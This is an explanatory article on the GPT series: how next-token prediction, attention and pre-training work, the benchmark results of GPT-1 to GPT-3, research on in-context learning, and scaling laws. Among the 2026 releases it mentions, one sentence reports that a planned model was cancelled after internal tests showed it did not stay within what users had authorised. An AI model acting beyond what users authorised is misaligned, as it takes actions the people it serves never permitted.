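# GPT models and ChatGPT as milestones toward general-purpose AI

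## What GPT models are and how the series developed

GPT models are a series of language models that the American company OpenAI has developed since 2018. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is an assistant that runs on these models. The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out on 17 November 2026.

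The GPT series matters partly because some people think it has led to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman was giving a personal view, and the company was not officially calling the model AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

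GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". "Generative" means the model can produce text, whereas many earlier systems could only sort text into categories. "Pre-trained" means the model goes through one long, broad round of training on ordinary text before any training for a particular use. A transformer is a type of neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers.

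### Predicting the next token

A GPT model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer (the program that translates between text and tokens) splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and then turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything. The tokenizer's makers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge pairs that often occur together, so frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that included all 256 possible bytes, so the model could handle any text, including computer code and misspellings.

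Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the example "The Earth revolves around the". A good model puts most of the probability on "sun" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. The table goes through the whole sentence word by word, treating each word as one token and using probabilities invented for illustration.

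| Text so far | Next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 0.05 |
| The | Earth | 0.002 |
| The Earth | revolves | 0.01 |
| The Earth revolves | around | 0.80 |
| The Earth revolves around | the | 0.95 |
| The Earth revolves around the | sun | 0.90 |

Multiplying the six numbers gives the probability of the whole sentence, about 7 in 10 million. In general, for a text of n tokens s₁ to sₙ,

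p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, start from this same formula. The result is tiny because a sentence can begin in a great many ways. The later rows are more telling. Grammar and usage make "around" likely after "revolves", but only a fact about astronomy makes "sun" more likely than "moon". A model that predicts well across all kinds of text therefore has to pick up a good deal besides spelling and grammar.

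To write, the model draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. ChatGPT composes its answers with this loop. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that at each step the model works from the user's question and the answer it has written so far. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers.

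Training uses the same probabilities. The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start out random, so its first predictions are useless. For each position in the training text, the training program computes a penalty called the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.90 for "sun" gives a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 would give a loss of 4.6. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

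Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. For the sentence in the table, it is about 11. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first GPT model reached a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of books.

### Attention and the transformer

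In the example, "sun" depends on "Earth", four tokens earlier. In a novel, the relevant word may be a hundred pages back. Recurrent neural networks, the dominant design of the mid-2010s, read text one word at a time and kept a summary of everything so far in a fixed-length list of numbers. Keller and Eisenmann describe two problems this caused. The network lost details from early in a long text as it read more, and training was slow because each step had to wait for the one before it.

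Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the running summary. The authors, most of them at Google, were working on machine translation. In their transformer, each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its possible meanings, and the network then revises every vector in the light of the others. The mechanism for this is attention, and it works as follows:

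1. From each token's vector the network computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens. A close match produces a high score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The output for that token is the average of all the values, with each value counted according to its weight.

As a formula, this is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" occurs earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features.

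Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations in parallel, and the model stacks many layers, 12 in GPT-1 and 96 in GPT-3. GPT models use only the decoder, the half of the original design that generates text. A mask in the decoder prevents each token from drawing on later ones, so the model can't look up the token it is supposed to predict. This allows the model to be trained on every position in a passage at once, since the positions don't have to be processed in order.

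This parallel training is a large part of why language models could grow so much. Vaswani and colleagues trained their biggest translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Fried reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra.

### From one system per task to one model

Ten years ago, teams usually built a separate system for each language task. They collected thousands of examples labelled with correct answers, trained a network to reproduce those answers, and tested it on held-out examples. A system built this way might translate well, but it could not tell a favourable film review from a hostile one. Radford, Wu and colleagues called such systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

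Among the earlier systems in the GPT-1 paper's results tables, a different one was best on almost every test. The Hidden Coherence Model was best at choosing the right ending to a short story, BiAttention MRU at answering reading questions from English exams for Chinese school students, and TF-KLD at spotting news sentences that mean the same thing. The direct way to make a more general system was to train it on several tasks together. In 2019, the two most ambitious attempts that Radford, Wu and colleagues knew of had combined 10 and 17 pairs of datasets and training goals. They doubted that people could keep producing datasets at the rate this approach would need.

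Pre-training avoids the shortage because the model learns to predict the next word in ordinary text, and the text itself supplies the correct answer. GPT-1 trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books, none of which needed labelling. OpenAI then fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task, and added little more than one new output layer for each task. The fine-tuned models beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks.

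That still required a separate fine-tuned copy of the model for each task, each with its own examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper on GPT-3, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. With GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers tried skipping fine-tuning. They described the task in the prompt, the text that the user supplies, and let the model continue the text.

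### The series from 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main releases. OpenAI has also issued many intermediate versions.

| Date | Model | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | One pre-trained transformer that researchers could fine-tune for many tasks |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | First attempts at translation, summaries and questions without fine-tuning |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | In-context learning: many tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
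| November 2022 | ChatGPT, on a GPT-3.5 model | Conversation, in a free product open to the public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Images as input, and much higher scores on professional and academic exams |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Text, images and audio in a single model |
| September 2024 | o1 | Long written reasoning before the answer |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Quick answers and longer reasoning in one system, which chooses between them |
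| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Much stronger direct use of ordinary software |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Better professional documents, at a much lower cost |

The main change across the first three rows is size. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, doubled each time, from 512 tokens to 1,024 and then 2,048. OpenAI did not publish the size of GPT-4.

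From 2022 on, the training OpenAI did after pre-training became increasingly important. ChatGPT's manner came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are predicted to prefer. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, belongs to the same line of work, though it lacks the GPT name. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

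GPT-6 Astra is meant to work as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Developers used to build a special connection for each program a model had to operate. Franzen (2026) explained in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that Astra can instead use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does.

The names Astra and Sol separate the models by price and by the difficulty of the work they are meant for. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI had planned to release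 GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after internal tests showed that the model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised, and released only GPT-6.1 Sol.

### What "milestone" can mean

OpenAI filed its 2019 announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications*, under the heading "Milestone" on its website. People in this field use the word for at least three things. One is a new technique, such as GPT-1's combination of a transformer with generative pre-training. Another is a model scoring far above earlier systems on a repeatable test. The third is a change in what people and companies do, regardless of the state of the underlying technology.

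A single release can be a milestone in one of these ways and not in the others. Brown and colleagues describe the pre-training of GPT-3 as similar to that of GPT-2, with a larger model, more varied data and longer training. The main advance was in what the model could do. ChatGPT is a more extreme case, because it brought language models to a mass public with very little that was technically new. OpenAI (2022) said in its announcement that it had used the same training methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model for following instructions, with slight differences in data collection. The underlying GPT-3.5 model had finished training early that year. Measured ability is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence about AGI, since a product can become popular because it is free and easy to use.

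A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many different tasks without rebuilding it for each, whatever its level of skill. AGI also requires a certain level of skill, roughly human-level ability across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on the exact standard. GPT-2 was general-purpose but far from AGI. The same model could attempt translation, summaries and reading questions, but OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

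## How one model came to do many tasks: GPT-1 to GPT-3

The table shows the three main ways to get a pre-trained language model to perform a task, using English-to-French translation as the example.

| Method | What the user supplies | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands of English sentences with their French translations | Yes, through further training |
| Zero-shot | An instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the sentence to translate | No |
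| Few-shot | Some translated examples, often with an instruction, and the sentence to translate | No |

A "shot" is an example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its context window. They also tested it with one example, which they called one-shot. In-context learning includes all these kinds of prompting, and its effects last only while the text stays in the context window.

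Fine-tuning usually produced the highest scores in 2020, but the model may pick up accidental patterns in its labelled examples that don't hold elsewhere. Giving the model only an instruction is the most convenient method, but the instruction can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which might confuse even a person because it doesn't specify the table's format.

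### GPT-1: pre-training, then fine-tuning

OpenAI trained GPT-1 in two stages. The aim of pre-training was to make this sum as large as possible:

L₁ = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

The u's are the tokens of the training text, k is the size of the context window, and Θ is the set of parameters. L₁ is the total loss with its sign reversed, so raising L₁ lowers the loss.

Radford and colleagues chose to train GPT-1 on BooksCorpus, a collection of unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. Its long, unbroken passages let a model learn how one page of a story relates to the next. This was impossible with another dataset of about the same size, because its sentences were shuffled.

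In fine-tuning, each example is a text x₁, …, xₘ with its correct label y, such as "favourable" for a film review. A new output layer, W, converts the network's final vector for the text, h, into a probability for each possible label:

P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) = softmax(hW)

The aim is now to raise L₂, the sum of log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) over all the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues also kept training the model to predict the next token in the same texts, so the full objective was L₃ = L₂ + λL₁, with λ = 0.5.

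Many tasks involve more than one piece of text. Earlier researchers often designed a special network for each arrangement of texts, whereas the GPT-1 team joined the pieces into strings. To test whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a dollar sign. For a multiple-choice question, they made one string per answer and had the model score each of them.

The table gives the results on all 12 tests. The tests use different measures, but a higher score is always better.

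| Test | What the model has to do | Best earlier score | GPT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, in several genres | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| SNLI | The same, with image captions | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| SciTail | The same, with science exam questions | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| QNLI | The same, with Wikipedia articles | 82.3 | 88.1 |
| RTE | The same, with news articles | 61.7 | 56.0 |
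| RACE | Answer reading questions from English exams | 53.3 | 59.0 |
| Story Cloze | Choose the right ending to a short story | 77.6 | 86.5 |
| QQP | Spot questions that mean the same thing | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two sentences are | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| MRPC | Spot news sentences that mean the same thing | 86.0 | 82.3 |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is grammatical | 35.0 | 45.4 |
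| SST-2 | Tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones | 93.2 | 91.3 |

To find out how much of this came from pre-training, Radford and colleagues trained the same network on the labelled examples alone. Its average over eight of the tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The drop varied widely between tests. The score for rating similarity fell from 82.0 to 30.9, while the score for matching news sentences fell only from 82.3 to 79.4. They also pre-trained and fine-tuned a recurrent network, which averaged 69.1. Removing pre-training therefore lowered the average more than replacing the transformer did. The extra next-token prediction during fine-tuning mattered little, since the average without it was 75.0.

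Pre-training on unlabelled text predated GPT-1. ELMo, released earlier in 2018, used vectors from a pre-trained recurrent network as extra inputs to a separate network for each task, and each of those networks needed many new parameters. ULMFiT, by Howard and Ruder, was closer to GPT-1. They pre-trained a language model and then fine-tuned all of it, but the model was a recurrent network and they used it only to classify text. GPT-1 applied the same method to a transformer and to a much wider range of tasks.

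BERT, which Google researchers released four months after GPT-1, was also a transformer that needed fine-tuning. It was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of the gap. Seeing both sides helps with comparing or classifying passages, and BERT soon overtook GPT-1 on such tests. However, filling gaps is poor preparation for writing, because a model generating text has only the preceding words to use. OpenAI stayed with next-token prediction.

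One small experiment in the GPT-1 paper pointed towards the next model. Radford and colleagues added "very" to the end of a film review and checked whether the pre-trained model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They devised similar tricks for other tasks. Performance rose steadily during pre-training, before the model had seen any labelled examples.

### GPT-2: learning tasks from ordinary text

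A system for a single task estimates p(output | input). A system for many tasks must also account for which task the user wants, so it estimates p(output | input, task). Designers had often built the choice of task into the network, for example with a separate component for each task. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues adopted McCann and colleagues' (2018) observation that words can specify the task just as well. A translation exercise then becomes one sequence consisting of the instruction "translate to french", an English text and a French text. The model produces the translation by predicting the next tokens.

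The GPT-2 paper, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", argues that a text predictor should learn such tasks because ordinary web pages contain many of them together with their answers. One page in GPT-2's training text quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model can reliably predict "parfum" there only if it has learned some French. Supervised training minimises the same loss as pre-training, but counts only the answer tokens. A model with the lowest possible loss on every token would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the answers.

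This argument applies only to a perfect predictor. Answers to any one task make up a tiny share of all text, so a real model can have a low average loss while doing that task badly. Radford and colleagues recognised that it was unclear how close training would get to perfect prediction in practice. In small preliminary experiments, language models learned several tasks by predicting text, but much more slowly than models trained directly on labelled answers.

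OpenAI needed varied text to train GPT-2. Its dataset, WebText, held about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few other users had liked. OpenAI removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it.

GPT-2 was very good at predicting text, which OpenAI had trained it to do. Without further training, it beat the best earlier results on seven of eight text-prediction tests. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. Its results on other tasks were much weaker.

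| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 89 for people |
| Summaries of news articles | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article, 32.8 for the best system |
| Translation, French to English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Translation, English to French | 5 | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |
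| Short factual questions | 4.1% | 30 to 50% for systems that could look up documents |

GPT-2's most encouraging score was in reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. But it often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. The factual questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford, the paper's lead author, got 14 out of 100 right.

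To get summaries, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after the article. People often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a summary online. Without the cue, the score fell to 15.0, so the model had learned from web pages what tends to follow those characters, which is consistent with the argument. But copying the article's first three sentences would have scored 31.6, well above the model's score. GPT-2's summaries also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. The translation scores look better given that OpenAI had tried to filter out non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

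The GPT-2 paper calls all these results "zero-shot", meaning that the researchers did not train the model specifically for the task. But the prompts for translation and factual questions contained worked examples, so those results were few-shot in the terms OpenAI adopted for GPT-3. Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 was still far from usable in practice.

### GPT-3: examples in the prompt

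GPT-3 was an attempt to get better results from the same approach with a much larger model. One of the tasks that Brown and colleagues invented for it was to recover a word after they had inserted a random symbol or space between its letters. A few-shot prompt for this task might look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols and write the original word.
g!a/r.d e!n = garden
w.i n/t!e.r = winter
b!r/i.d g!e =
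```

The model continues the text, and the correct continuation is "bridge". GPT-3 was right 8% of the time when given only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100 examples.

Examples also helped on LAMBADA, for a different reason. Without them, nothing in the prompt indicates that the missing word must end the sentence, so a language model may choose a word that continues it. With completed examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86%. The same format lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the series by almost 20 points.

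TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and GPT-3 had to answer from what it had learned in training, without looking anything up. It scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The best earlier model under the same restriction had scored 60.5% after fine-tuning on such questions. GPT-3 did less well on Natural Questions, where answers often depend on fine details from Wikipedia. It scored 29.9% few-shot, against 36.6% for the fine-tuned model.

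GPT-3's accuracy in arithmetic fell steeply as the numbers grew longer. With examples in the prompt, it solved every two-digit addition and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of those with four digits and a tenth of those with five. It solved 29% of two-digit multiplications. Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers. They searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17, and the model's mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1. That suggests it was doing some form of calculation, though unreliably.

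A more general worry was that GPT-3's training text included the tests. Brown and colleagues had meant to remove them, but a bug left some in. They rescored each benchmark without the questions that might have been in the training text, and most scores barely changed.

On several tasks, GPT-3 did little better than guessing. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing, and rewording the prompt did not help. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. The smaller models in the series scored about 33%, which is chance with three possible answers, and GPT-3 did only somewhat better. When given words spelled backwards, GPT-3 restored under 1% of them correctly.

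Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on WiC and ANLI because it processes text in only one direction, while both tasks involve looking back and forth between two passages. A model like BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word, might have an advantage. The letter tasks are hard for a different reason, because the model receives tokens that often cover most of a word and has to work out the spelling inside them.

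GPT-3's few-shot results were uneven but competitive with some fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8 when given 32 examples per task. A large version of BERT, fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0.

### Do the examples teach the model anything?

In in-context learning, the model may learn a task from its prompt or recognise one that it learned in pre-training. Brown and colleagues left the question open and expected the answer to differ between tasks. GPT-3 must have learned French during pre-training, since a few dozen sentence pairs in a prompt could not teach it the language. Brown and colleagues thought that unscrambling words, or using a made-up word after reading its definition, was more likely to be new to the model.

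*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a model learns from the examples in its prompt. Normally each example pairs an input with its correct label, such as a glowing film review with "positive". The experiment replaced the labels with random ones, so the glowing review might be labelled "negative". If a model learned the task from the pairs, this should ruin its performance. The paper tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, using 16 examples per prompt and 26 datasets in total.

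Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Prompts with random labels still worked much better than prompts with no examples.

Min and colleagues then changed other features of the examples to find out what was helping:

- Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually cost 3 to 16 points.
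- Replacing the labels with unrelated English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself.
- Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, removed most or all of the benefit.

So the examples mostly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them. The models already associated a glowing review with the word "positive". Min and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning new tasks from the prompt if learning is defined strictly, as picking up the relation between inputs and labels. They were learning under a looser definition that includes adapting to the format and the range of answers.

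There are good reasons to be cautious about the strict conclusion. The averages hide some large effects, including a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on a dataset of financial phrases. Random labels are also a fairly weak test, because when there are two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance. Kim and colleagues (2022) used reversed labels, which are always wrong, and found that classification got substantially worse. Above all, the datasets were standard language tasks of a kind common in web text, so the models may have ignored the labels because they could do the tasks without them.

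A probabilistic account explains why a model might behave this way. Suppose that pre-training has taught it many tasks. Faced with a prompt, it can in effect weigh up which one the user has in mind:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | question, task) × p(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks. To take an invented case, if each example is four times as likely under the right task as under its closest rival, five examples make the right task about a thousand times more likely (4⁵ = 1,024). That is why so few can be enough. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a result along these lines. If the pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, then under mild assumptions a model can pick up any of them efficiently from a prompt. In this setting, they wrote, in-context learning is more about identifying the task than about learning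 it.

The idea that examples help GPT-3 identify a task it already learned in training is less convincing for tasks that rarely appear in ordinary text. GPT-3's success at removing symbols inserted into words rose from 8% to 67% as examples were added to the prompt, and web text probably contains few instances of this task. Part of the gain could still come from the examples making the instruction clearer.

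Larger experiments on artificial tasks support the view that examples can do more than show a model which task to do. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter argues that in-context learning meets a standard mathematical definition of learning, in which a learner given enough examples will, with high probability, make few errors on new cases. He tested four models on nine kinds of problem about strings of symbols that follow exact rules, with 0 to 100 examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, whereas in the experiments by Min and colleagues it had largely levelled off after eight. We would expect this difference if a model only has to identify a familiar task but has to learn more about an unfamiliar one from the examples.

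### How a transformer uses its prompt

Other researchers have looked for the mechanism inside the network. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pattern of attention that completes repeated sequences. An attention head is one of the attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. Imagine a story about a character with the invented name Vorrin Tald, and treat each name as one token. When "Vorrin" appears a second time, the model predicts "Tald" as follows:

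1. In an earlier layer, one head has copied information about the previous token into each token's vector. The vector for the first "Tald" therefore records that "Vorrin" came before it.
2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, searches for a token that followed "Vorrin" and finds "Tald".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "Tald" as the next token.

The rule works for any two tokens, even if they never occurred together in training. The network learned the procedure in pre-training, but the fact that "Tald" follows "Vorrin" comes entirely from the prompt. This is a clear but very basic case of a model acquiring something new from its context.

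Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic went further and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. A looser version of the mechanism could match tokens that are similar rather than identical, so that a question about one film review would draw on the answer to another. They examined 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, during a short period when the model also became much better at using earlier text. Design changes that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the model improved. When the researchers switched off the induction heads in small models, most of this ability to use earlier text disappeared.

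For large models, they had only correlations, and they called their case preliminary. Their measure was also broad. It compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, so any use of earlier text improves the figure, even if it wouldn't help with a few-shot task. This may be why accounts differ on how big a model must be for in-context learning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the original threshold at around 100 billion parameters and notes that it has been shrinking. Induction heads, however, appear in two-layer networks.

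*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the switching-off experiment on somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance without their induction heads, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have used the sequence in some other way too. All three models are far smaller than GPT-3.

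Another proposal is that transformers carry out a learning algorithm as they read. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small transformer on prompts that list pairs of numbers, and the model has to predict the number that completes the last pair. Such models can match the accuracy of least-squares regression, the standard method for fitting a line to data. This is weak evidence that they run the same method internally, because different procedures can be equally accurate on familiar problems. *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025) disputes that they do, based on tests with data unlike their training data.

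Some models appear to combine what they read with what they already know. In one test in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the correct label appears in the prompt, but next to the wrong example. A model can still pass by recalling the right pairing from training and using the prompt only to narrow down the possible labels. That fits the results with random labels well, because those prompts also contained the right set of labels in the wrong places. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, likewise concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to running an independent symbolic algorithm.

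Few-shot scores don't show how much a model gets from its examples, because different procedures often lead to the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) distinguishes copying the answer pattern of the most similar example from combining information from several examples to handle a case that none of them covers. Suppose a prompt introduces invented words in which one ending marks colour and another marks size. A question about a new pairing of endings requires combination, and copying the nearest example gives a different answer. The experiment changes the meanings in every prompt, so the model can't rely on a fixed rule from training. The ability to choose the right answer from a list developed on a different schedule during training from the ability to produce it without one. A rise in few-shot accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at combining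 what it reads.

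## Why larger models were expected to improve, and how far they did

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and OpenAI had evidence that the extra size would help. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 came out, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a language model's loss falls along a predictable curve as the model grows. Researchers call a formula for such a curve a scaling law.

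### The first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues, nearly all of them at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three formulas for the loss L, one based on model size, one on dataset size and one on compute. Each applies when the other two factors are not limiting performance.

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters
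- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of training tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations)

These are power laws, which means that multiplying N, D or C by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. The exponents are small, so the percentages are too. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which lowers it by 5%. Doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 3%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much computation. Later studies have mostly found similar exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports an exponent near 0.05 for computation in nearly every study that fitted a pure power law.

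The gains were slow but very regular. The trend for computation held across eight orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. OpenAI could therefore expect a lower loss just by building a bigger version of the same design. But Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the curves took this form, so they could not firmly predict how far the curves would continue.

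Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curves had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly and so the loss can't reach zero. The formulas also contradict each other if extended far enough, because the one for computation eventually predicts a lower loss than the available text would allow. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

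"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also addressed how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. It recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits that advice, since OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

### The Chinchilla correction

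Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition needed to make a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. For GPT-3, this gives

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

almost exactly the 3.14 × 10²³ that Brown and colleagues reported.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked whether this computation could have produced a better model. They trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. By their estimate, a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens of training text.

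Hoffmann and colleagues traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to two differences in method. The steps by which a model's parameters change should shrink during training, on a schedule that matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models, so their short runs gave worse results than a matched schedule would have. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split between model size and amount of training text shifts somewhat at larger scales.

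Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a single formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. For GPT-3, the three terms are 1.69, 0.061 and 0.251, which add up to about 2.00. The table compares GPT-3 with two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

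| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (6ND) | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.04 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The figure for GPT-3 is hypothetical, since the formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text and OpenAI used different text. Training Chinchilla also took nearly twice as much computation as training GPT-3. With GPT-3's computation, the formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for a model with about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, so a better balance of parameters and tokens accounts for more than half of the gap between the two models.

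Gopher is the fairer comparison, and DeepMind built Chinchilla to test the formula against Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large, varied collection. Because it was smaller, it also needed much less computation to run.

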